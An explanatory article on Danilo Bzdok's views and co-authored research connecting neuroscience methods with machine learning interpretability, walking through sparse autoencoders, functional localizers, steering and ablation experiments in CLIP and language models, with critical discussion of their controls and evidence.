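# Danilo Bzdok on neuroscience methods and machine learning interpretability

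## Who Danilo Bzdok is and what he has said about brains and AI models

Danilo Bzdok is a physician, neuroscientist and computer scientist in Montreal. He is an associate professor in the Faculty of Medicine at McGill University and holds a research chair at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. For most of his career he has used machine learning to study brains. Since 2025 he has also co-written papers on what happens inside AI models.

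In that second kind of research, called interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained model's behaviour by what happens inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the particular parts and steps that produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists have spent much longer trying to explain another huge network that nobody wired by hand. They have developed many methods for doing so and have documented well how those methods mislead. Bzdok holds a doctorate on each side, so his view of what the two fields can offer each other is worth knowing.

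That view is spread across a 2024 interview, a 2025 workshop report, his lab's descriptions of its projects and his co-authored papers; he has not set it out in a single essay or talk. His own remarks on the subject are fairly short, and the detailed comparisons between the two fields come from other people.

### From brain scans to language models

Bzdok has a medical degree and two doctorates. He received the first, in brain-imaging neuroscience, from the Research Center Jülich in Germany in 2012. The second, in computer science, was on the statistics of machine learning, and he completed it in France in 2016 at INRIA Saclay and the Neurospin imaging centre. According to his profile at the Mila institute, his research aims to find the "key computational design principles underlying human intelligence". Much of that research uses large medical datasets, such as the UK Biobank, which has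 500,000 volunteers.

The Bzdok Lab's website lists fourteen people besides Bzdok, most of whom work on topics such as Alzheimer's disease, genomics and psychedelics. Three have projects that connect neuroscience with the design or inner workings of AI. Praneet Suresh, a doctoral student in computer science, studies the mechanistic interpretability of large models and, separately, altered states of consciousness. David Payette, a master's student, draws on the asymmetry of the brain for ideas about attention mechanisms in language models. Karan Bali plans to look for new uses of neuroscience in AI. So interpretability is a recent and fairly small part of the lab's work. In its better-known work with language models, the lab uses them as research tools, as in a 2024 article in *Neuron* on what they offer neuroscience and a 2025 study in *Cell* of how clinicians diagnose autism.

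Bzdok argued for using language models as tools in IVADO's *Interview with Danilo Bzdok, Scientific Co-Director, Research Programs and Academic Relations* (May 2024). IVADO is a publicly funded AI consortium that joins McGill with four other Quebec institutions. He said the models can process biological sequences such as DNA much as they process sentences. He also said they can label records, voice recordings and film scenes that people now label by hand, and that those labels could lead to new ways of classifying mental functions and brain diseases.

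His last and most ambitious suggestion is that language models may help to "audit and edit" the human-made notions with which neuroscientists approach the brain. He reasons that a narrow, hypothesis-driven experiment depends on the validity of the terms used to frame it. For example, an experimenter who scans people during a "working memory" task and again during a control task has already assumed that working memory is one thing and that the task isolates it. If either assumption is wrong, the scan will not correct it. Bzdok wants neuroscientists to be humble enough to accept that better theories may exist than the ones they inherited, and bold enough to look for them with data-driven analysis.

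A language model would have difficulty auditing these notions because it absorbed them from text written by people, including neuroscientists. It might still help show where researchers use a term inconsistently, or where two terms mean the same thing, but Bzdok does not describe in the interview how such an audit would work.

He also says there that scientists perhaps "need to partner with AI to have a shot at understanding" the networks in their own heads. He is mostly talking about the volume of research, although the quote alone sounds like a claim that artificial networks resemble brains. He describes a field of more than 100,000 researchers, split into groups that seldom read one another's work, and says no human can put their findings together. None of the uses of AI he lists requires examining the model's internals.

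### What there is to see inside a model

His later remarks concern what happens inside AI models, so some terms need explaining. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models and many vision models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain how it handles text in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.

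A layer computes something from the vector that reaches it and adds the result to that vector. The running vector, which includes everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of a single unit for a given input. A layer's activations together form a vector, so one can treat them as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

Most units do not stand for one thing, and many respond to several concepts at once. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 attempt in which researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of what the units of a smaller model, GPT-2, respond to ("military related words", for instance). The explanation tracked the unit's real behaviour well for more than 1,000 units, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but not for the vast majority.

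Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable, such as "dog" or "legal text". The further an activation vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. A layer can hold more features than it has units as long as only a few are active at once, which interpretability researchers call superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that superposition is also one of the founding observations of computational neuroscience, where it has a different name.

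A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one computation. Keller and Eisenmann recount an example in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers traced two steps inside the model, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

### The 2025 workshop and the two hemispheres

In February 2025, Bzdok attended a workshop on language models, linguistics and neuroscience at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He reported on it for IVADO in *AI Meets Neuroscience* (Bzdok, 2025). The report lists themes from the discussions, so it is not always clear how much a given remark reflects his own opinion.

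Bzdok writes that positional encoding and other mechanisms show "intriguing parallels" with how populations of neurons may process information. A transformer takes in all the tokens of a text together, so it needs positional encoding to represent their order. Bzdok names no particular neurons or experiments and qualifies the comparison with "may", so it is hard to conclude much from it.

Bzdok writes that it remains a challenge to pinpoint how distinct semantic concepts are represented, "even with direct neural recordings". Brain researchers usually have much less detailed data than that. Functional MRI measures brain activity through blood flow, in small blocks of the brain called voxels. By Keller and Eisenmann's figures, a typical voxel of 27 cubic millimetres averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. By contrast, researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly.

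The GPT-2 experiment showed that concepts are also hard to find in transformers, where crude instruments are not the obstacle, so crude instruments can't be the only reason they are hard to find in brains. At least some of the difficulty seems to come from the way large networks spread concepts across many units, which researchers can study in a model without a scanner or a patient. This is probably the best reason for a neuroscientist to take up interpretability, although Bzdok does not draw that conclusion in his report.

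Bzdok also notes that children learn language from far less data than language models need, and he calls this an unresolved discrepancy between biological and artificial systems. This counts against the comparison, because systems that learn language so differently may well not store it in the same way.

The first papers Bzdok co-authored on the internal workings of AI models appeared later in 2025, including one on Prisma, a software toolkit for studying vision models. The closest thing to a newer public statement from him is Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an unsigned article about another of these papers, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2025), *From Noise to Narrative*. In the article, the team compares a model that activates concepts in response to pure noise to a person who sees familiar shapes in clouds, which is an illustration for general readers rather than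 a finding about people.

Bzdok has an older interest in the two halves of the brain. In 2021 he published "How does hemispheric specialization contribute to human-defining cognition?" in *Neuron* with Hartwigsen and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to the publication list in McGill University's *Danilo Bzdok, MD, PhD*. Payette's project uses brain asymmetry as a starting point for finding improvements to attention in language models.

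Other researchers have since found a different kind of link between hemispheres and language models. They use an encoding model, a regression that predicts a person's brain activity for a text from a language model's activations for the same text. At each voxel, they check how well the predictions correlate with data not used to fit the regression. In early studies, the resulting maps looked much the same on both sides of the brain, which was odd because the left hemisphere dominates for language in most people. With larger and more capable models, a difference between left and right appeared and grew.

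*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) follows this difference through the training of one model, OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released copies from successive stages. The asymmetry emerged along with the model's formal linguistic competence, roughly its command of grammar. This is good evidence that a language model has to get grammar right before it can pick up the asymmetry in the human data, but it is not evidence that the model has anything like two hemispheres or would work better with them, which a project like Payette's would have to establish.

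### The same methods under two sets of names

Similarities between the methods for studying brains and transformers are easier to document than similarities between brains and transformers themselves. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose using neuroscience methods to examine the inner workings of AI systems, then bringing interpretability methods back to neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) go through neuroscience methods one by one and ask what each could do for interpretability. Keller and Eisenmann match two pairs of methods directly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare what happens in each field when researchers interfere with the system. Bzdok did not co-write any of these works, and he does not draw such parallels between methods in the interview or the workshop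 report.

| In brain research | In AI models | What researchers do | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis | Linear probes | Train a simple classifier to read information off a pattern of activity | Keller and Eisenmann; He and colleagues |
| Representational similarity analysis | The same method, under the same name | Compare which inputs produce similar patterns of activity | Keller and Eisenmann; He and colleagues |
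| Functional localizers | Search for selective units | Contrast two kinds of input and pick out the parts that respond more to one | He and colleagues |
| Lesions and temporary silencing | Ablation | Switch a part off and see what fails | He and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Stimulation | Steering | Add activity and see what changes | Hu and colleagues mention both but do not pair them |

The first pair is the closest. Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods "essentially equivalent". In both, the researcher records activity for many labelled examples and trains a linear classifier to recover the label. The activity comes from voxels in a brain or from a layer of a model. In one study they describe, a classifier trained on activity from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

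Representational similarity analysis adds a step in which the researcher measures how alike the activity patterns are for each pair of inputs and enters the results in a square table with one row and one column per input. Researchers can then compare a table from a brain region with one from a model layer without deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit. Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2008, and others later applied it to deep networks.

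To find the parts of the brain that process faces with a functional localizer, researchers show people faces and then other objects, and keep the areas that respond more to faces. The same procedure works on the units of a neural network. He and colleagues warn that the result is a correlation, because a part can respond to faces without helping to recognise them. Classifiers have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could identify an object's category from activity in large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Language models can similarly encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

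Lesions and ablation go further than observation because they change the system, but Hu and colleagues find a problem with them in both fields. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Similarly, when researchers ablate some of a transformer's attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step), later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

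Stimulation and steering are the loosest match in the table because Hu and colleagues never compare the two. They list microstimulation among the methods that showed that face-selective neurons are causally involved in seeing faces, and they list steering among the ways to test a model component.

They do think interpretability has repeated some of the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists began with single cells that responded to a face or a tilted bar, and only later studied the information that populations of cells carry together. Researchers on vision networks also began with single units that seemed to detect particular objects. They then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, although manipulating some selective units did affect the model's behaviour.

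## Finding concepts inside a network and locating them

Researchers have to find a trained model's concepts because the model does not come with a list of them. Bzdok and his co-authors use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. Other researchers have applied the functional localizer, a method from brain research, to language models. Both methods readily find features or units that look meaningful, but it is much harder to show that the model actually uses them. SAEs can pass the usual tests even when there is little to find.

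### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE works on the activation vector, x, of one layer at a time. Suresh and colleagues study the vision half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. There, x is a list of 768 numbers for each patch of the image.

The SAE first computes a strength, fᵢ(x), for every feature i in its dictionary. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights, adds a learned offset and replaces any negative result with zero. For CLIP the dictionary has 49,152 features, or 64 for each dimension of x. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, which is a vector of 768 numbers with length 1. The SAE then tries to rebuild x from the strengths and the directions:

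x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + b

Here b is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. Nobody tells the SAE what its features should be. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many activations, to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The rebuilt vector is x̂, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term adds up all the strengths and multiplies the sum by λ, a number the researcher chooses. This penalizes every active feature, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. The number of active features for an input is called L0. Training can't reduce L0 directly, because it adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and a tiny step usually doesn't change the count.

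A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "snow" with direction (0, 1) and "dog sled" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and λ be 0.1. A photo of a sled team gives x = (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild x exactly as 3 × "dog" plus 4 × "snow", with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, or as 5 × "dog sled", with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Training favours the lower penalty, so only one feature is active and L0 is 1.

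The names come last. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and decides what they have in common.

### Concepts from pure noise

Suresh and colleagues asked what an SAE would find when the input images were only random static. They generated 1.3 million such images, as many as there are photographs in the training set of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They ran the images through CLIP and trained a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers, using only the activations that the static produced.

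To learn what the features stood for, they then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP. For each feature in a random sample, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured how similar the 16 labels were in meaning by averaging the cosine similarity between the labels' vectors in CLIP. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They called a feature pure if its average was above 0.75.

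Many features passed. In layer 3 the features mostly responded to position and texture, such as the weave of a dishrag. Layer 6 had features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and layer 12 had features for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns. When the team added some of the features to CLIP's activations, CLIP also changed its label for an unrelated picture.

An SAE trained on static learned a direction along which the activations for static vary, and real elephants lie far along that direction. This striking result shows that CLIP's trained layers push even meaningless input along directions that matter for real pictures, but it doesn't show that CLIP represents an elephant when it gets static. The purity threshold is hard to judge, because Suresh and colleagues give no comparison figure for 16 photographs picked at random.

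They also trained a second set of noise SAEs from different random starting weights and measured what proportion of all the features found in either set appeared in both. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. They take the dip as a sign that CLIP explores a wider range of concepts in its middle layers. But CLIP had the same weights both times, so the dip may just mean that there are many roughly equally good ways to split up a middle-layer activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, list sensitivity to the random starting point among the known weaknesses of SAEs.

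### Shuffled pictures and shuffled text

In their second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on real photographs and text, then scrambled the input and counted the active features. They cut photographs into squares 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide and rearranged the squares. For text, they used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and shuffled single words or runs of 2, 6, 10 or 30 words.

They found more concepts in scrambled inputs than in intact ones, though one might expect fewer. The increase tended to be larger when the scrambling was finer. The table gives some of their averages for the finest scrambling.

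| Input and layer | L0, ordinary | L0, scrambled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, layer 3 | 1,007.9 | 1,007.9 | none |
| Images, layer 6 | 966.4 | 1,004.3 | +38 (4%) |
| Images, layer 9 | 965.1 | 965.8 | +0.6 (under 0.1%) |
| Text, layer 3 | 13.3 | 13.1 | −0.2 (−1%) |
| Text, layer 6 | 32.0 | 43.7 | +12 (37%) |
| Text, layer 9 | 67.6 | 149.0 | +81 (121%) |
| Text, layer 11 | 31.6 | 85.7 | +54 (171%) |

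Suresh and colleagues present the two peaks, 38 extra features at layer 6 and 81 at layer 9, as the same phenomenon in two kinds of input. But the number of active features more than doubles for text, while for images it rises by 4% in one layer and by less than 1% in every other. The largest proportional rise for text is in layer 11 of 12, so the text effect isn't quite a middle-layer effect.

For images, the SAE uses about 966 features to rebuild a CLIP activation vector with only 768 dimensions, so it is barely sparse. This is because the team set λ to 0.00000001 at layer 6, which means training hardly penalized active features. A rise of 38 active features in an SAE this dense is weak evidence about concepts.

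### Does the model impose the meaning?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers "impose coherent, steerable conceptual structure even on pure noise", and use more concepts as the input gets less orderly. But the extra features may come from the SAE rather than the transformer, because they trained the SAE on ordinary input, and scrambled input produces activations unlike those it learned to reconstruct.

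The toy dictionary shows how this could happen. Suppose a scrambled photo gives x = (4, 3) instead of (3, 4). No single feature points in that direction, so the exact reconstruction with the lowest sparsity penalty is now 1.75 × "dog" plus 3.75 × "dog sled". L0 rises from 1 to 2 because the vector lies between directions in the dictionary and the SAE needs two of them to reconstruct it, not because the model has added a concept.

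Scrambled photographs are unfamiliar in a low-level way too. This version of CLIP splits an image into patches 32 pixels wide. The scrambled squares are 28 pixels wide and don't line up with the patches, so scrambling puts artificial edges inside nearly every patch.

Reconstruction error would be a natural first check, since an SAE that handles scrambled input badly will often rebuild it badly. In their appendix, Suresh and colleagues report reconstruction quality for ordinary input, where the SAEs account for 99% of the variance in the image activations and 81% at layer 9 for text, but not for scrambled input or for the SAEs trained on noise. Even good reconstruction would not rule out that the SAE handles scrambled input badly, because the toy SAE rebuilds (4, 3) perfectly and L0 still doubles. A better check would be to train a fresh SAE on scrambled text and see whether it also needs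 twice as many features. If it does, the activations have probably become more complicated.

They also report no control with an untrained network, which would show how much of the result depends on what CLIP or Pythia has learned. The results in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* are a good reason to want one. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. As in the GPT-2 experiment, a language model wrote the explanations, then tried to use them to pick out the words that activate each feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

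The random copies are useless as language models, so their features can't reflect anything learned. These features mostly respond to a single token, which makes them very easy to explain. In the trained models, but not the random copies, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests they become more abstract.

That difference gives Suresh and colleagues some support. Their noise features go from textures in early layers to elephants in late ones, a progression that an untrained network seems to lack. But the photographs that show this progression were run through a trained CLIP, whose late layers already group pictures by object. Even for a random direction in layer 12, the photographs with the strongest responses might be related.

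Korznikov and colleagues tested something close to this in language models. They trained SAEs with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values, so that it could learn much less than usual. On real activations, mostly from the language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used individual features to detect known concepts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

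They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test whether SAEs could recover them. In the more realistic version, where some features are far rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction, including the 99% for CLIP, is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

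Neither set of controls used CLIP or the purity test, so they don't refute the noise experiment, but they do show that readable features are easy to obtain. The claim that scrambled text activates more SAE features in Pythia looks solid, but Suresh and colleagues did not run the controls needed to show that the model is imposing meaning on that text.

### Why pictures need so many features

The very high counts for images also appear in an earlier paper by Bzdok and nine co-authors, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). *Prisma* presents an open-source toolkit for vision and video models. The toolkit gives researchers a common way to read and change the activations of more than 75 models, and it includes more than 80 trained SAEs. Vision researchers had mostly had to build their own versions of tools that language researchers already had.

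While testing the SAEs, Joseph and colleagues found that CLIP needs about 500 or more active features per image patch. SAEs for GPT-2 Small need between 12 and 74 per token, for a comparable quality of reconstruction. They offer four possible explanations:

- Images may simply carry more information than text, and without the pattern found in language where a few items are very common and most are rare.
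- The units of input differ in size. CLIP splits an image into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens. If one spreads the 500 features over 20 times as many pieces, the count is about 25 per piece, which is within the range for language.
- CLIP also has a special extra token that gathers information about the whole image. It behaves differently from ordinary patches and may need more features, especially in later layers.
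- Researchers developed the training methods for SAEs on language models, and methods made for vision might find sparser features.

They don't choose between these explanations. The adjustment for patch size is neat, but each patch still has only one activation vector, and rebuilding it still takes 500 features. The last explanation is the most worrying for the experiments on noise and shuffling, because it would mean that the counts partly reflect how people currently train SAEs. But it is testable, since anyone can use Prisma to train better SAEs.

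Joseph and colleagues also noticed that replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's imperfect copy sometimes made CLIP slightly better at its task. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. This is another reason not to assume that an SAE shows exactly what a layer contains.

### A brain localizer for language models

In neuroscience, a functional localizer for language compares a person's brain responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 18 language models.

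They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". They recorded every unit at the output of every layer, or 131,072 units in a model like LLaMA-3-8B. They then used a t-test to rank the units by how much more active each was for sentences than for non-words, and called the top 1% the model's "language network".

The team switched these units off in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models all continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units switched off, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units switched off instead, it finished the sentence correctly. Switching off just 0.125% of units, chosen by the localizer, caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests, while switching off random units made little difference.

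The selected units also behaved like human language areas in some respects. They responded most to sentences and much less to arithmetic or computer code. When the team used only a small number of units to predict activity in people's language areas, the selected ones did better than random ones.

In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), the senior researcher Martin Schrimpf compares the damaged models to people who lose language after a stroke while "everything else is intact". He adds that the team didn't test whether the models' other abilities were intact. This is a big omission because the best evidence for a separate language network in people is that patients can lose it and still reason and do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model receives every task as text, so a model that can no longer process sentences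 can't show whether it can still reason.

The localizer worked less well for other abilities. The team looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units that process other people's beliefs by comparing stories about a mistaken person with stories about an outdated photograph. Only three of the ten models seemed to have specialised reasoning units, and four had units for beliefs.

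They had used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so bigger models might have done better. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, and the results were worse. Switching off the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than switching off random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the *least* active units did the most damage. Units selected by the mathematics localizer also mattered more for questions about beliefs than units selected by the belief localizer.

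So the method seems to work for language but not for reasoning. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that it works for grammar. They used localizers to find units for 67 features of English syntax in seven models, and showed that the models' grammatical performance depends on those units.

The failure for reasoning could mean that models have no specialised reasoning units, or that the localizer can't find them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give good evidence for the second. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They estimated which units affect the answer, rather than which are most active. For example, they gave a model "86 + 15" and then "86 + 16", and measured how much each unit's activation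 changed. They then multiplied that change by how strongly the unit influences the model's preference between the two answers. This method is called attribution patching.

Tasks that use the same brain network in people shared 12.9% of their most important units in the models, compared with 3.0% for tasks that use different networks. Disrupting the top 0.1% of units for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues also found the separation that the EPFL team could not test, since disrupting units for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on the other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else.

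This supports the neuroscientists' map of abilities more than it supports their localizer. Han and colleagues took the four domains from brain research, and the models' units fell into roughly the same groups. But the study's method requires measuring exactly how much every unit influences the answer, which nobody can do in a brain.

### How video models represent motion

Sonia Joseph and Blake Richards, *Prisma*'s lead and last authors, later worked without Bzdok on *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026). They and their co-authors looked for physical quantities inside two types of model that learn from video by filling in missing parts. They trained simple classifiers and regressions on each layer's activations to find where they could read out each quantity.

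One test used pairs of videos in which one shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, one of the two types of model, the classifiers could barely tell the videos apart, with an accuracy of around 50%. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. With simulated videos of a rolling ball, the researchers could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through.

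Many units at that depth respond most to one direction of motion and gradually less to others, and together their preferred directions cover the full circle. Neurons in the motion areas of the primate brain do the same. Joseph and colleagues cite this as a parallel with biological vision, along with the fact that speed appears before direction in both systems. The first parallel may not mean much, because directions form a circle and a ring of overlapping preferences is a natural way for any network to represent them. The shared order of speed and direction is harder to dismiss.

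The ring was only part of the code. The researchers found one direction in activation space that carried information about the ball's motion, removed it, and looked for another, repeating this 40 to 50 times before the information ran out. Pushing the activations along one of these directions barely changed the motion they could read out, while pushing along all of them together set it almost exactly.

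An SAE gives every feature a single direction dᵢ. This works for a concept like "dog" if the model stores it along one line, but the SAE would split the motion of a ball into dozens of features, none of which controls the motion by itself. A researcher who examined those features one at a time, as people usually do with SAEs, could easily conclude that the model had no usable representation of motion.

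## Changing features and units to test what they cause

A feature that is active whenever a text is about football may still have no effect on the model's summary of that text. To test this, researchers change the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

In ablation, researchers set the feature to zero. If the output gets worse, it depended on either the feature or something else the change disturbed. In steering, they add the feature to an input that lacks it, which tests whether the feature is enough to produce an effect. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison in a network than in a brain because they can run the identical input twice with only one feature changed.

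### One steering step

Suresh and colleagues steered the features that they had found by training SAEs on static. They took a feature i with direction dᵢ and a neutral photograph that doesn't activate it. CLIP processed the photograph normally up to the feature's layer. There they replaced the activation vector x with

x′ = x + α·dᵢ

and let the remaining layers run. The number α sets how hard they push. In the toy example with two units, pushing (3, 4) along "dog" with α = 10 gives (13, 4).

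Then they checked CLIP's label for the photograph. CLIP turns the photograph and each candidate caption, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", into vectors, and picks the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the photograph's. The push succeeded if the label changed to the feature's own label, which comes from the photographs that activate the feature most. For example, pushing an elephant feature had to make CLIP label a picture of something else as an elephant. The team tried a range of values for α and called a feature steerable only if the push succeeded on all 32 neutral photographs.

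They show the share of features that passed in each layer only in a graph, without exact values. In the text, they call the number "non-negligible" and say it was highest in the early and middle layers. Far more features passed the purity test than passed this one.

The rule of 32 out of 32 is less strict than it sounds. When α·dᵢ is much longer than x, the later layers receive almost the same vector for every photograph, so 32 matching labels may be little more than one result repeated 32 times. The team also reports no comparison with random directions. A random direction might sometimes pass too, since the photographs that lie furthest along it could well show the same object that CLIP reports when a large multiple of the direction is added. A pass does show that CLIP's later layers can turn this direction into the expected label, but not that they do so for ordinary photographs, where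 the feature is much weaker.

### How many features can steer CLIP

Bzdok and Suresh also worked on a more systematic study of steering. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on real photographs and measured steering by degree. They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and recorded the probability it assigned to each word v for a picture, first normally, P(v), and then with one feature set to a high value in every patch, P̃(v). The steerability of feature f is

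S_f = average over pictures of Σᵥ (P̃(v) − P(v))²

If the feature moves all the probability to one new word, S_f is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten new words, each gets 0.1, and S_f is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The team counted a feature as steerable when S_f was above 0.1, so its effect had to fall on fewer than about ten words.

They raised each feature to a strength of 150, beyond which nothing further changed, as one would expect if steering had overwhelmed the effect of the image. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" feature did this, while an "apache" feature spread its effect over helicopter words such as "aviation" and "rescue". Typically, 10–15% of features were steerable in CLIP's deeper layers, whereas Suresh and colleagues found steerable features mainly in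 the early and middle layers. The two studies used different SAEs and defined "steerable" differently, so it remains unclear where in CLIP steering works best.

Most features had little effect, or an effect spread over hundreds or even thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these features may not matter to CLIP's output, some may work only in combination with others, and some may have no suitable word in the vocabulary. The second possibility fits the result from the video models, where pushing along any one direction barely changed the motion that researchers could read out. The measure also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that promotes two synonyms.

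The team presents SAE features as much better for steering than CLIP's own units. With a quarter of the features in layer 11, they could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 with a quarter of the units. But the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has units, and a similar proportion of each is steerable, so the SAE helps mainly by offering many more directions to try.

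### Switching off features to correct CLIP's mistakes

Joseph and colleagues used ablation in a more practical test. CLIP sometimes relies on a clue that happens to go with the right answer. Blond hair misleads it when it has to tell men from women in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, it has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background misleads it. If SAE features for blondness or backgrounds cause these mistakes, switching those features off should reduce them.

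The researchers compared pictures with and without the misleading clue and selected the features that were more active with the clue by a certain margin. This is the logic of a functional localizer followed by a lesion. They chose the margin on a second set of pictures and measured accuracy on a third. Under a strict rule, the margin had to work well for both overall accuracy and accuracy on the group of pictures where CLIP did worst. A relaxed rule allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy. The table gives the best result for the worst group across all layers.

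| What the team switched off | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Selected features, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Selected features, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Random features, relaxed rule | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Selected units of CLIP itself, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |

The random features changed almost nothing, even though they were tried in as many layers and kinds of SAE and so had as many chances to help by luck. The improvement therefore depends on which features the team selected, but it is modest. If the worst CelebA group had 180 pictures, which fits the percentages, the strict rule corrected six more of them and the relaxed rule 16 more. For Waterbirds, even 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so CLIP must still be using the background through features that the SAE didn't isolate or the team didn't select.

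A third test used photographs with misleading text. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of another object, CLIP may label it a tiger. The team found 495 features linked to written text, about 1% of the dictionary, and switched them off. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence, which adds a learned token to the captions, scored 73%, 66% and 83%. The team's claim to the best performance therefore depends on either a one-point lead on the second set or the results of combining the two defences, which were 73%, 67% and 88%.

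### Predicting and suppressing hallucinations

Suresh and colleagues used features to predict and reduce hallucinations. In their main experiment, a hallucination is a claim in a summary that the original article doesn't support. Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a second model rated each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated).

The team predicted the ratings using only the features that were active while Gemma read the article. For each of 16,384 features, they took the highest activation anywhere in the text. They then fitted a regression that condenses these numbers into four weighted combinations, and tested it on articles left out of the fit. Of the five layers they tried, layer 11 worked best, with an R² of 0.271, and layer 18 gave no useful prediction.

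An R² of 0.271 means that the regression accounts for 27% of the variation in the ratings. When the team predicted only whether a summary would score above or below the median, they were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to decide which summaries to check first, but it can't replace the check because the prediction is wrong for about one article in four.

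The prediction also doesn't show why some articles lead to worse summaries. For example, a long article gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, so if Gemma also does worse with long articles, the features could predict hallucination without causing it. Suresh and colleagues don't compare their regression with one that uses only length or topic.

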